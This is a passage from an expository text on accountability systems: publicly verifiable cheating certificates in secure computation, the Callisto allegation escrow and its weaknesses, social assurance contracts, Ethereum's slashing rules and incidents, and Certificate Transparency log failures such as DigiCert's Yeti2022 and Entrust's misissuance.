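Here Cert* is any certificate the attacker can produce after dealing with the honest party, n is a security setting such as key length, and μ(n) shrinks towards zero faster than one divided by any power of n. This is the accuracy property applied to certificates.

Even if both parties must sign every message, a cheater who can quit after seeing the other party's request never has to sign the incriminating answer. Suppose Alice has to send Bob three scrambled copies of a program, and she tampers with one. Bob picks two to open and inspect, and they use the third for the real computation. If Bob asks to open the tampered copy, Alice disconnects. Bob will suspect her, but none of the messages she signed incriminates her, and she can blame the network. If he leaves the tampered copy closed, she continues and the cheating succeeds.

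Alice therefore has to commit before she knows what Bob will inspect. Asharov and Orlandi use oblivious transfer, in which Alice supplies an answer for every choice Bob could make, and Bob receives only the answer for his choice, without Alice learning which it was. She can still quit before the transfer, but then she hasn't cheated. If she goes ahead, Bob has a two-in-three chance of receiving a signed answer that exposes the tampered copy.

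The signature must cover Bob's choice as well as the answer. Otherwise Alice could supply the same harmless answer for every choice, and Bob couldn't show a judge that it answered a different question. The transfer also fails unless all of Alice's signatures are valid, so she cannot sign only the harmless answers. A longer version of *Calling out Cheaters* (2012) corrects a technical problem in the published construction of this signed transfer.

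Alice can also cheat by planting a faulty key that works only if she has guessed one bit of Bob's data correctly, and then watching whether he runs into an error. If Bob splits each bit into three random parts, he catches this with probability 3/4. The whole protocol then guarantees detection with probability ε = 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2.

A certificate can also harm the accuser. In one design that Asharov and Orlandi reject, Alice can prove that Bob cheated only by publishing her secret key, which Bob can then use to read her private data. Their definition therefore requires that a published certificate reveal nothing about the accuser's data. In the rejected design, a dishonest Alice might also frame Bob by finding a different key that makes his honest, signed message decrypt to something forbidden.

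Public proof makes a lower detection rate sufficient. Let U_h be Alice's payoff from honesty, U_c her payoff from successful cheating and U_f her payoff if Bob catches her. Honesty pays better when

ε > (U_c − U_h) / (U_c − U_f).

Suppose honesty is worth 0 to Alice and successful cheating is worth 10. If she loses 10 when only Bob knows she cheated, he must catch her more than half the time to deter her. If she loses 90 when everyone knows, catching her more than one time in ten is enough, and the parties can use a less demanding protocol with fewer copies. The loss of 90 is an assumption that depends on other companies reading the certificate and refusing to deal with her. *Efficient Compiler to Covert Security with Public Verifiability* extends the approach to more than two parties, any of whom may then have to persuade the rest.

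### Accusations that stay sealed

All of this relies on signed messages. Sexual assault usually leaves no such record, and the main evidence is often the victim's word. *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) describes a reporting system for such cases, built by an American non-profit of the same name. The parties are people, not agents, but the same problem can arise wherever an accuser has no proof and the accused can retaliate.

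By one estimate, fewer than one in ten survivors of assault at college report it to any authority. In Callisto's survey of more than 200 survivors, most thought reporting was not worth it unless they knew of another victim. Repeat offenders commit an estimated 90% of college assaults, so other victims often exist, but each waits for someone else to report first.

An allegation escrow keeps accusations sealed until a set number of people have named the same party. Callisto sets the number at two. Its method, called secret sharing, relies on the fact that at least two points are needed to determine a straight line.

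The accuser enters something that identifies the accused, such as a phone number. With the help of a server that never sees the phone number, her computer converts it into three numbers, a, k and π, which are the same for everyone who enters that phone number. π is a label for finding matches. k is the key that unlocks the accusation, and together with a it defines the line

Y = aX + k.

Her computer calculates one point on this line, using a value of X derived from her account. It sends that point, the label and the locked accusation to Callisto's database, but sends neither a nor k.

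This example uses a = 5 and k = 11, and replaces every result with its remainder after division by 17. (Callisto uses a prime slightly larger than 2²⁵⁶ instead of 17.) The first accuser has X = 2, so Y = 5 × 2 + 11 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 4, and her point is (2, 4). The second has X = 6, so Y = 5 × 6 + 11 = 41, which leaves 7, and her point is (6, 7).

The point (2, 4) alone gives no information about the key, because each of the 17 possible keys has exactly one line through it. For example, Y = 2X + 0 passes through the point, and so does Y = 10X + 1, since 21 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 17. With both points, X rises by 4 while Y rises by 3, so the slope a must make 4a leave a remainder of 3. Only a = 5 works, since 4 × 5 = 20. Then k = 4 − 5 × 2 = −6, which becomes 11 after adding 17. An accuser who files twice gets the same point both times, so she can't unlock her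 own accusation.

The points are encrypted, and only lawyers outside Callisto's staff hold the keys to the identifying details. When two entries have the same label, each accuser gets her own lawyer, who contacts her and helps her decide what to do. A court order served on Callisto would produce only data its staff cannot read, and attorney-client privilege is meant to protect what the lawyers learn.

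The accuser gets a dated record and may learn that someone else has accused the same person, without having to be the first to come forward. The accused gets some protection because a single accusation stays sealed and a lawyer reviews any match before anything else happens. But the accused can't respond while the accusations are sealed, and the system checks only that two entries name the same person, not that either is true.

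*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* reports that 13 universities with over 100,000 students had adopted Callisto's earlier system. Survivors who visited its website were five times as likely to report as those who did not, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to 4. Visitors may already have been more inclined to report, so the escrow probably caused only part of the difference.

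### Fake accusers and corrupt escrows

With a threshold of two accusations, a single false one can unseal a genuine one. Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin (2019), in *Cryptography for #MeToo*, found that Callisto's 2018 design did not tie an accusation to the accuser's real identity. A dishonest user could submit accusations under made-up identities until they reached the threshold, exposing genuine accusers too early. The dishonest user could also file under another user's name, framing that person as a false accuser.

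An offender can use the same trick to find out whether anyone has accused him. Kuykendall and colleagues imagine a system with a threshold of three in which Bob accuses himself twice under false names. If somebody has already accused him, the total reaches three, and the escrow notifies his false identities of the match. A system that checks identities forces Bob to recruit two friends instead. It can't stop the friends from accusing him, but they risk punishment because the lawyers will learn their names if there is a match.

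Callisto relied on invitations and the lawyers' judgment to keep out false accusers. According to Culture of Respect's *Callisto Vault* page, the service is now open to anyone with an active email address at an American college. Wider access helps more survivors find a match but also lets in more people who might abuse the system.

A corrupt escrow poses a different danger, because it can learn about accusations without filing one. The same phone number always produces the same label π, so a dishonest user can obtain Bob's label and a database operator who helps her can count how often it appears. A thief who stole the key server's secret could compute labels for many likely names and search the database for them, so Callisto splits the secret between two servers with different administrators. Even an honest key server records when each user files, and an offender with access to that record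 might guess who filed shortly after an assault.

Kuykendall and colleagues designed a replacement in which each accuser adds a group signature. Anyone can check that a registered user made the signature, but identifying that user requires several servers to cooperate, which they do only when the threshold is reached. Arun and colleagues also divide the escrow among organisations with different interests, so that a minority of them learns nothing about who accused whom, though a dishonest majority could still open everything.

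Their design also lets each accuser choose her own threshold. Suppose three people accuse the same official, with thresholds of 2, 3 and 5. All three accusations stay sealed, because no one else accepts a group of two and the person with a threshold of 5 won't join a group of three. If a fourth accuser arrives with a threshold of 3, the escrow opens the accusations with thresholds of 2, 3 and 3 and keeps the other sealed. Someone accusing a powerful employer can therefore require more fellow accusers than someone accusing a classmate.

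Rajan and colleagues object that people find it hard to trust a group of organisations because it's unclear whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong. They add that whoever checks identities learns who is using the service. Arun and colleagues address the second concern by having everyone register early, for instance when joining a company, so that registering doesn't reveal who uses the service. But whoever registers users can also create fake ones, and a fake user can file false accusations, leaving nobody to punish.

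### Speaking only together

Escrows rely on the assumption that victims will file once it is safe. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (Cashman, 2026) analyses when that assumption is reasonable. A social assurance contract collects signatures for a controversial statement in private and publishes them together only if enough people sign to protect one another. The paper's example is a letter to an employer that becomes public once 200 employees have signed it. If too few sign, the organiser destroys the letter and the signatures. Crowdfunding sites apply the same principle to money, but exposing a name cannot be undone the way a donation can be refunded.

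Suppose one employee has already criticised a policy in public. Four colleagues agree with her but fear retaliation. One will sign a letter if it would then have at least two names, including his own. Another needs three names, and the last two need five each. If people sign in public, the first two colleagues join and the total reaches three. It stops there because either of the others would bring it only to four. All five would be safe together, but neither of the last two can safely sign first in public. A contract can collect their signatures privately and publish them at the same moment.

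The two could instead agree to post their names at noon, but one might lose her nerve and leave the other exposed. Under Cashman's assumptions, no method that relies on separate public acts can guarantee safety past this point, so someone has to hold the missing signatures before publication. A public call to action can still work if enough people are likely to turn up and everyone accepts some risk. It also creates no secret list for the employer to steal.

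If signing involves no loss and leaks are impossible, signing is never worse than abstaining, because the contract publishes a name only in a group that protects the signer. But everyone abstaining can also be stable, since one extra signature may change nothing. Small losses from signing make this problem worse. Suppose two people each gain 10 if both sign, but each loses 1 by signing, whether or not the other signs. A person who expects the other to sign with probability p gains 10p − 1 on average by signing, so she should sign only if p is above 0.1. If each thinks the other's probability of signing is below 0.1, neither signs, even though both would benefit if both signed.

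Cashman's main result also assumes safety in numbers, meaning that adding a name never makes the other signers less safe. This is plausible for a petition but less so for accusations, because one proven liar among five accusers can discredit the other four. His contract verifies who signed but not whether they are sincere, so it helps an organised smear campaign as well as an honest minority.

### Proof and testimony

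The two receipts for item 7 convict the seller whoever produces them, and a hundred copies of them prove no more than one.

Additional accusations strengthen a case only if the accusers are independent. Suppose any given competitor has a one-in-a-hundred chance of falsely accusing an honest seller. If two competitors act independently, the chance that both accuse it is one in ten thousand. If they coordinate, the chance could be as high as one in a hundred, in which case the second accusation adds no evidence. The problem is extreme in a market of agents, because one operator can run fifty agents that all make the same accusation. The threshold would have to be based on the number of operators rather than agents, and somebody would have to check which agents belong to whom.

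A proof can be checked without knowing who the accuser is, although a receipt used as proof may reveal the buyer's name. An escrow, by contrast, can hide accusers only temporarily. It must eventually reveal them to someone, because its main defence against false reports is the accusers' fear of being identified.

A market could reasonably fine a seller automatically as soon as two contradictory receipts appear. Two matching accusations justify an inquiry in which the seller can respond, and perhaps some caution from other traders in the meantime, but not an automatic fine.

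## Ethereum: automatic fines for contradictory votes

Ethereum already imposes automatic fines of this kind. It is a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. They add transactions in blocks, each containing the hash of the previous one. Nobody owns the ledger, so the participants vote to agree on which block comes next.

Each voter, or validator, is a program with its own signing key and a bond of at least 32 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. One operator may run thousands. Validators earn rewards for voting on time. A larger bond, up to 2,048 ETH, gives a vote more weight. At the end of September 2026, the bonds totaled 43.8 million ETH, over a third of all ether, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026).

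### Double votes and surround votes

Ethereum divides time into slots of 12 seconds and epochs of 32 slots, or 6.4 minutes. In each slot, one randomly chosen validator proposes a block. The block that marks the start of an epoch is called a checkpoint. Once per epoch, every validator signs a vote that names a source checkpoint, which already has enough support, and a target checkpoint, which the validator wants to add. A vote written 98 → 99 has its source in epoch 98 and its target in epoch 99.

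When votes worth two thirds of all bonds make the same link, the link's target becomes justified. A justified checkpoint becomes final once another two-thirds majority links it to the next checkpoint. A shop can then treat every payment up to the final checkpoint as settled.

A validator casts a double vote when it signs two different votes with the same target epoch. For example, if two rival blocks both claim to be checkpoint 99, a validator that signs 98 → 99 for each of them has cast a double vote. This is like the double sale of item 7, with a checkpoint in place of a machine part.

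In a surround vote, the span of one vote encloses the span of the other. If the sources are s₁ and s₂ and the targets t₁ and t₂, this means

s₁ < s₂ and t₂ < t₁.

Suppose a validator votes 98 → 99, which helps make checkpoint 98 final, and later votes 97 → 100 on a rival chain that leaves out checkpoint 98. A ban on double votes alone would not cover this, because the two votes have different targets.

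The test for both offences takes two lines of code, reproduced in *Part 3* of the Eth2 Book, Benjamin Edgington's handbook on Ethereum. The rules also forbid a validator to propose two different blocks for the same slot. A PeerReview witness has to rerun a program to find a fault, but anyone can check the evidence against an Ethereum validator by verifying two signatures and comparing a few numbers.

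### From discovery to fine

Votes travel openly across the network, and some operators run software that compares each new vote with earlier ones and broadcasts any contradictory pair. The validator that proposes the next block can include the pair as evidence, and all the other computers check the signatures and whether the votes break the rule before they accept the block. An invented accusation fails this check, so accusers don't have to post a bond. The accused has no right of reply, because the rule has no exceptions like the buyer's release in the market.

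The punishment, called slashing, begins once the evidence is in a block. Ethereum's *Electra* contains the rules in force since the 2025 Pectra upgrade. A validator with 32 ETH immediately loses 1/4096 of its bond, or 0.0078 ETH, and joins the queue for expulsion. It cannot withdraw the rest for at least 8,192 epochs, about 36 days. Meanwhile, it pays the usual charges for missed votes, even if it keeps voting. On day 18 it pays a second fine, whose size depends on how many other validators committed offences around the same time.

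The reporter's reward is also 1/4096 of the offender's bond. The code can split it, with seven eighths going to whoever found the contradiction and one eighth to the proposer. But the Eth2 Book's *Part 2* explains that Ethereum doesn't use the split, because a proposer could copy the finder's evidence and claim both shares. The proposer therefore keeps the whole reward, and the finder earns nothing unless it is also proposing a block. Edgington thinks enough people search for contradictions anyway, and one is sufficient. An analysis of slashings up to May 2023, *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023), supports him, finding that the network dealt with 81% of the violations within ten slots, or two minutes.

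Before Pectra, the first fine was 1/32 of the bond, 16 times the reporter's reward of 1/512. The two amounts are now equal, so an operator that reports its own validator in a block it proposes gets the whole first fine back, leaving only the later penalties as a deterrent.

Evidence also has to surface in time for a fine. A validator that leaves voluntarily can withdraw its bond about 27 hours after it stops voting. Contradictory votes that surface after the withdrawal still prove a violation, but Ethereum can no longer take the bond.

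### One offender or a third of them

The fine on day 18 is

min(B, 3 × B × S / T),

where B is the offender's bond, T is the total of all bonds, and S is the total of the bonds whose owners committed offences within 18 days before or after.

For a validator that offends alone, B and S are both 32 ETH. With T at 43.8 million, the fine is 3 × 32 × 32 / 43,800,000, or 0.00007 ETH. The charges for 36 days of missed votes come to about 0.05 ETH. Adding the first fine brings the total loss to about 0.058 ETH, less than 0.2% of the validator's bond. At the average yield in September 2026, the validator would earn that back in 25 days.

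If validators with a third of all bonds offend together, S is T/3 and the formula gives 3 × B × ⅓ = B. Each loses its entire bond, and together they lose 14.6 million ETH.

| Share of all bonds involved | Fine on day 18 for a 32 ETH validator | Approximate total loss |
|---|---|---|
| One validator | 0.00007 ETH | 0.058 ETH |
| 1% | 0.96 ETH | 1.0 ETH |
| 10% | 9.6 ETH | 9.7 ETH |
| One third or more | 32 ETH | 32 ETH |

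The group's combined fine is 3S²/T until it reaches the maximum, so a group twice as large pays four times as much. The fine grows this way because one contradictory vote can hardly harm the ledger, but a third of the votes can split it.

The formula also gives operators a reason to avoid failing together, for instance by using different software or data centres. The Ethereum Foundation (2020), which supports the network's development, saw this as a way to encourage decentralisation. But S includes everybody's offences, related or not. An operator that misconfigures one machine in the same month as a large attack could lose its whole bond. Thousands of honest operators could also lose theirs if a program that runs a third of all validators had a bug that made it vote twice.

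### Why a split exposes a third of the voters

Ethereum's voting rules are designed for accountable safety. A short proof shows that if two final decisions conflict, the signed votes are enough to identify violators holding at least a third of all bonds, without implicating any honest validator.

Count the total of all bonds as 1. Let P be the validators that signed one decision and Q those that signed the other. Each group holds at least 2/3, so their overlap holds at least

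2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3.

If the decisions concern the same epoch, every validator in the overlap cast a double vote. If they concern different epochs, suppose checkpoint 98 became final through the link 98 → 99, and a rival chain without that checkpoint later made checkpoint 105 final. If the rival chain has its own justified checkpoint in epoch 98 or 99, two majorities voted for different targets in the same epoch, and the validators in both cast double votes. If it has no justified checkpoint in either epoch, one of its links must go from before epoch 98 to after epoch 99. That link surrounds 98 → 99, so the validators that signed both links cast surround votes.

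The usual security guarantee for such a system applies when dishonest validators hold less than a third of the bonds. Accountable safety covers the case in which they hold more. *Accountability and Reconfiguration* (Freitas de Souza, Kuznetsov and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2021) applies the same overlap argument to systems of replicated servers, where the two sets of signatures again serve as proof against everyone who signed both.

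### The availability-accountability dilemma

The overlap exists only because each decision needs two thirds of all bonds, including those of offline validators. If validators with more than a third of the bonds are offline, nothing can become final. A ledger could avoid this by counting only online validators' votes, but then it would lose its accountability.

*The Availability-Accountability Dilemma and its Resolution via Accountability Gadgets* (Neu, Tas and Tse, 2021) proved that no single ledger can be both available and accountable. Suppose 50 of 100 validators are dishonest. They pretend to be offline and secretly build their own chain while the honest 50 build the public one. Later, an accomplice presents the secret chain and claims never to have received anything from the other side. A judge then has two conflicting ledgers with 50 signers each. No validator signed both, and each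 group appears to have been offline while the other worked. The judge can't reject either ledger for having too few signatures, because an available ledger has to work even when few validators are online. Any verdict might therefore convict the honest half.

The theorem is stronger than this example. If participants can come and go freely, a ledger that keeps running with even a small fixed share of dishonest participants cannot guarantee that any fixed share of the culprits will be identified after a split.

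Neu and colleagues' remedy is to keep two ledgers, the shorter of which is the beginning of the longer. The longer ledger keeps growing no matter who is offline, and is reliable as long as more than half of the online participants are honest. At intervals, a randomly chosen leader proposes one of its blocks as a checkpoint, and everyone votes. If two thirds of all participants accept, the ledger up to that block becomes accountable, meaning that a later contradiction would expose at least a third of all participants. When too many people are offline, the accountable ledger stops growing, and it catches up after they return. Users choose which ledger to rely on. A coffee shop might use the longer one and accept a small risk that a payment will be reversed, while a car dealer would rather wait for the payment to reach the accountable one.

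In a test of a prototype with 4,100 participants around the world, the longer ledger grew steadily and the accountable part repeatedly caught up, even when a quarter of the participants misbehaved. Checkpoints took on average a fifth as long as under the protocol Ethereum then used, which several published attacks had shown to be insecure.

Ethereum also continues to add blocks when it cannot make them final. If this lasts for more than four epochs, an emergency rule called the inactivity leak gradually reduces the bonds of absent validators until those still voting hold two thirds of the total still bonded. The Ethereum Foundation wanted the network to survive even a world war. Under this rule, validators lose money for not voting, without proof that they did anything wrong, whereas PeerReview would only have marked them as suspected.

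The leak also creates an exception to accountable safety. Suppose a broken connection divides the validators into two equal halves for a long time. Each half sees the other as absent and reduces the other's bonds in its own copy of the ledger. Eventually the two halves can finalize conflicting decisions, although no validator has signed both decisions.

### Who gets fined

Rated's *Slashings*, a running tally with data up to March 2026, counts 573 slashed validators in 151 incidents, though it can only include violations that somebody noticed. People running a few validators of their own had 227 of the slashed validators, and three companies had another 257 (Kraken 108, Bitcoin Suisse 99 and Ankr 50). Double votes and surround votes are much more common than double proposals, which made up only 18 of the first 248 cases.

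Almost all of these cases seem to have been accidents. As far as Edgington can determine, every case but one came from an operator running the same key on two machines, perhaps to keep the validator online if one failed. When both machines are running, they may see slightly different versions of the chain and sign different votes. The exception was a validator that attacked a relay, a service that passes ready-made blocks to proposers.

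In October 2023 this happened to 20 validators run by the operator Launchnodes. Lido, a service that pools customers' ether and distributes it among operators such as Launchnodes, published the timeline in its *Post Mortem*. The slashings continued for another ten slots, or two minutes, after a contributor noticed the first ones. All 20 validators had been slashed by the time Launchnodes confirmed that it had switched off its machines.

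On 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed 39 validators belonging to Ankr. According to SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025), Ankr had mistakenly started a second copy of the validators during maintenance while they were already running on SSV, a system for sharing a validator's work among several machines. SSV detected the slashings at 13:17. Ankr shut the machines down at 13:45 and confirmed the cause two hours later.

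In March 2026, Ethereum slashed six validators run by one of Lido's smaller operators. The first fine for all six was less than 0.047 ETH, or about $100, and Lido's *Minor CSM Operator Slashing* estimated the total loss at under 1 ETH. Before the Pectra upgrade, the first fine alone would have been 6 ETH.

### Punishment without regard to intent

The record hardly supports the claim in *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, on Ethereum's website, that such offences are "very difficult to do accidentally" and indicate malice. There is still a good case for fining accidents, because two contradictory votes look the same whether the operator planned an attack or forgot to switch off a backup. If accidents were exempt, attackers would disguise attacks as accidents, and investigators would have to rely on logs that the operator controls.

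The SSV case shows how awkward that would be. About an hour and a half before the Ankr incident, Ethereum slashed another validator connected to SSV. SSV's logs contained only one of the two signatures, so SSV concluded that the other came from elsewhere. SSV may well be right, but outsiders have only its records to go on, and Ethereum could impose the fine without knowing where the other signature came from.

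Operators can also prevent these accidents fairly easily by keeping each key in one place and using software that records past votes and blocks contradictory ones. Fining operators regardless of intent gives them a reason to do so.

The formula uses the number of offenders as a partial, rough substitute for intent, since an attack needs many validators and an accident usually involves few. A lone saboteur pays the same 0.058 ETH as a careless hobbyist, and a widespread software bug would cost its victims as much as a conspiracy of the same size. So far the number of offenders has hardly mattered. The largest incident in Rated's tally involved 77 validators. With bonds of 32 ETH each and today's total bonded ETH, the fine on day 18 would be about 0.005 ETH per validator.

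Whoever writes the rules must therefore decide how severely to punish accidents. Ethereum's developers set the first fine at 1/128 of the bond when the system started in 2020, then raised it to 1/64 and later to 1/32. Edgington wanted to abolish it, objecting that its only effect had been to punish small operators for configuration mistakes. The Pectra upgrade instead cut it by a factor of 128. Pectra also raised the maximum bond from 32 to 2,048 ETH, and the old rate would have fined the largest validators 64 ETH for a single mistake. Kiln, a company that runs validators, describes the new rules as more permissive towards errors that don't threaten the network.

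The person who made the mistake may also not be the one who pays the fine, because it comes out of the validator's bond, which in a pooled service belongs mostly to customers. Lido requires its smaller operators to deposit their own money, and in the March 2026 case this deposit covered the loss.

Lido does consider intent when a committee decides on the penalty. Twice in the second quarter of 2025, an operator's faulty setup produced a block whose rewards went to nobody. Both operators reported the problem themselves and repaid the money. According to Lido's *Community Staking Module Committee*, the committee found no malice and charged no additional fee. Such leniency encourages operators to report their mistakes, but everyone has to trust the committee's judgement, and Ethereum's validators have no committee they all trust.

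### What contradictory votes cannot prove

Slashing punishes only contradictions. A validator can censor a user by leaving her payment out of its blocks without signing two conflicting statements, and it can claim that the payment never arrived or that others offered higher fees. Validators with more than a third of the bonds can stop all final decisions by refusing to vote, and the only evidence of this is their absence.

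A validator can also save money by voting for a block without checking its transactions. Homoliak, Hruby and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Verifier's Dilemma and Staking Pools Adversely Affect Decentralization of Ethereum* that the protocol cannot detect this. A vote cast blindly is identical to one cast after checking.

Some harms don't break any of Ethereum's rules. In October 2026 the wallet provider MetaMask began withdrawing thousands of validators because their rewards had been redirected to an unexpected address (Jones, 2026, *MetaMask Starts Ethereum Validator Exits After Staking Incident*). The bonds were not stolen. Ethereum lets a proposer name any address for its transaction fees, so the network had no violation to punish.

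People can still punish a validator when the code cannot. Helius, a company that provides services for the blockchain Solana, describes a practice called social slashing. If a validator does serious harm, the others agree outside the system to restart the network from a version of the ledger in which the offender has lost its bond. They can judge each case on its merits, including cases of censorship. But this takes a lot of coordination and can begin only after the harm, and Helius reports that Solana's community has never used it against a validator.

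Without contradictory signatures, accuracy depends on the majority's judgement, and the majority might expel a validator that is merely unpopular. The majority's decision also does not bind everyone. In 2016 most Ethereum users adopted a version of the ledger that reversed a large theft, but a minority kept the original, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

People may still have a decision to make even when proof of a violation is complete. Ethereum records its fines in the ledger, and a successful attack would produce two ledgers, both apparently final. Neu and colleagues leave punishment and recovery after such a split to arrangements outside their protocol. Freitas de Souza and colleagues automate more of the recovery by expelling the servers that signed both versions and merging the versions. Merging works well for a list of documents, because the result can include everything from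 both versions, but it doesn't help when the versions give the same item to different buyers.

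## Certificate Transparency: public logs and removal by browser makers

On Ethereum, code checks the evidence and takes the fine. In Certificate Transparency, which is used on the web, the evidence is just as public, but people decide on the penalty. The accused are organisations rather than agents, either certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' keys, or operators of the logs that record the certificates.

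When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site sends its public key in a certificate. The certificate is a statement, signed by an organization called a certificate authority, that the key belongs to that web address. Every browser has a list of authorities it accepts. An authority is supposed to check that whoever requests a certificate controls the address. If it gives a certificate for the bank's address to somebody else, that person can intercept a customer's connection, pose as the bank and read her password, and the browser will show no warning.

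Hundreds of certificate authorities issue tens of millions of new certificates a day, according to *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026). Any authority can issue a certificate for any web address, so a bank depends on authorities it has never dealt with. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed that browsers reject any certificate that its issuer has not submitted to a public log. All the major browsers now do this.

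### A signed promise to publish

Before issuing a certificate, the authority usually sends a draft to several logs. Each log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, typically 24 hours. The authority puts the SCTs into the final certificate, and the browser checks the logs' signatures. Browsers don't accept the draft, but the authority is as responsible for a wrong draft as for a wrong certificate.

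Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires promises from two logs for certificates that last up to 180 days and from three for longer ones. At least two different organisations must run these logs. A dishonest authority that wants to keep a certificate out of public view therefore needs help from at least two log operators.

The bank, or a monitoring service it uses, has to read the new log entries and spot any certificate the bank never requested, because logs publish certificates without checking whether they are legitimate. The authority's signature proves who issued the certificate but not that it is wrong, since an outsider can't tell from the log who controlled the address. Treitz and Künnemann assume that the monitor learns this from the owner. Mistakes of form, such as a missing field, are easier to prove because anyone can compare the certificate with the published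 rules.

Authorities can also delegate signing to intermediate authorities, which they must list in a public database. When an intermediate issues a bad certificate, Treitz and Künnemann's procedure assigns blame to the intermediate if it is listed, and otherwise to the authority that approved it.

### A tree of four certificates

In a hash-linked log like PeerReview's, proving that an old entry belongs to the log means supplying every later link. Certificate logs have millions of entries, so they use a Merkle tree, which allows much shorter proofs. The operator hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains:

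certificate: H(0 ‖ certificate)
pair: H(1 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a certificate.

As a small example, suppose each certificate's hash is a two-digit number, and combining a left hash L with a right hash R gives the last two digits of 7L + 3R. Four certificates have the hashes 12, 45, 30 and 81. The first pair gives 7 × 12 + 3 × 45 = 219, so its combined hash is 19. The second pair gives 7 × 30 + 3 × 81 = 453, so its combined hash is 53. Combining these two hashes gives 7 × 19 + 3 × 53 = 292, so the root is 92.

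```
            92
          /    \
        19      53
       /  \    /  \
      12  45  30  81
```

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed statement is called a tree head.

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. For the third certificate, the operator supplies the hashes 81 and 19. The reader hashes the certificate to get 30, combines 30 with 81 to get 53, and combines 19 with 53 to get 92, which matches the signed root. The proof contains one hash per level of the tree, so for a log with 65 million certificates it requires at most 26 hashes, or 832 bytes.

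A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the operator also signed a tree head when the log had three certificates. The third hash, 30, had no partner then, so the operator combined it directly with 19 to get the root, 7 × 19 + 3 × 30 = 223, or 23. To show that the two tree heads are consistent, the operator supplies 19, 30 and 81. The reader combines 19 with 30 and gets the old root, 23. She combines 30 with 81, and 19 with the result, and gets the new root, 92. The same 19 and 30 appear in both calculations, so the first three certificates haven't changed.

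If the operator had replaced the third certificate with one whose hash is 31, the new root would have been 13. With a real hash function, the operator could not find any hashes that fit both signed roots.

### Split views and broken promises

A log operator can help a dishonest authority by signing a promise to log a certificate and never adding it. Once the deadline has passed, the promise and the log's failure to prove inclusion are evidence against the operator. But the promise is inside the certificate, which perhaps only the victims of the attack have seen.

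The operator can also show two groups different copies of the log, which is called a split view. In *Gyokuro*'s (2026) example, browsers see a copy that contains the malicious certificate, and monitors see one that doesn't. In the four-entry tree, browsers might get the root 13 and monitors the root 92. Each group can check inclusion and consistency for years without finding a fault, because each copy grows correctly.

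A split view is a form of equivocation. Two signed tree heads with the same number of entries and different roots prove it, but somebody has to compare them. Laurie and colleagues wanted everyone who checks logs to exchange tree heads, a practice called gossip, but left the method to a later document.

Browsers could also ask logs for inclusion proofs, but each request would reveal to the log's operator which site the user was visiting. For users who opt in, Chrome instead sends Google a random selection of the certificates and promises they encounter, and Google checks whether the certificates were added to the logs as promised.

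Treitz and Künnemann used Tamarin Prover to compare these arrangements. Basic Certificate Transparency identifies the culprits only if the logs are honest. Chrome's auditing removes this condition for the users who take part. Gossip does not, because the tree heads all match if an operator leaves a certificate out of every copy of the log. However, auditing reveals part of the participants' browsing history to Google, which could also receive a bad certificate and do nothing about it.

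The analysis also found a way to frame an honest log. An attacker who controls the network could replay a message the log sent before it added a certificate, making the certificate seem to be missing. Auditors avoid this by using an authenticated connection to the log.

Monitors do most of the routine checking by downloading every new entry, recomputing the root and comparing it with the signed one. Chrome's own monitor tests whether logs are available, consistent and operating as promised. According to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), engineers take turns handling its alerts and aim to respond within 24 hours. They may contact the log's operator, discuss the problem on a public mailing list and eventually retire the log.

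### A log retired over a single bit

On 30 June 2021, Andrew Ayer's monitor found a mismatch in Yeti 2022, a log run by the company DigiCert. The root the monitor calculated from the first 65,569,149 entries differed from the root DigiCert had signed. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) traces the fault to entry 65,562,066. DigiCert reported that one bit had changed before it signed the tree head. Ayer computed the correct hash, flipped its bits one at a time, and found that one flip produced the hash in the tree.

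The proof was complete, and anyone could repeat it. DigiCert couldn't repair the log without a certificate that matched the damaged hash. It also couldn't sign a corrected root, because two different signed roots for 65,569,149 entries would have proved equivocation.

Chrome retired DigiCert's Yeti2022 log effective 21 July. O'Brien (2021) wrote in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* that there was no evidence that DigiCert was at fault, and that faulty hardware or even a cosmic ray could cause such an error. Ethereum would have fined an operator for an accidental double vote, but Chrome only stopped relying on the log for new certificates. Promises the log had signed before the cutoff still counted if the certificate also had one from a log in good standing. Website owners with the usual embedded promises didn't have to do anything. Ayer counted seven earlier log failures, none of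 which had affected web users.

### Entrust's missing field

Entrust had issued certificates for more than two decades when Ryan Dickson reported a fault to it on 4 March 2024. Dickson worked on Chrome's programme for certificate authorities but wrote in a personal capacity. Some of Entrust's extended validation certificates, for which an authority also verifies the organisation behind a website, lacked a required link to its policies. Entrust confirmed the mistake the next day and published Paul van Brouwershaven's incident report, *Entrust* (2024), on 6 March in Mozilla's public bug tracker. (Mozilla makes the browser Firefox.)

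The rules required Entrust to revoke the certificates within five days. It refused and kept issuing certificates with the same fault. Entrust argued that two sets of rules conflicted, that the missing link harmed nobody, and that replacing over 24,000 certificates would burden its customers, including banks and governments. It proposed changing the rule instead.

Anyone could join the discussion. One participant used the public logs to show that Entrust was still issuing faulty certificates, and another used them to list affected customers, including JPMorgan Chase and Delta Air Lines. Others pointed out that another authority had revoked 2.7 million certificates in five days, and that Entrust could restore the link until the rule changed. A representative of Mozilla told Entrust to stop issuing the certificates and to explain the delay in a separate report. Entrust corrected new certificates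 on 18 March and agreed to revoke the old ones. By 1 May it had revoked 14,736 of the 26,668 certificates, or 55%, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024).

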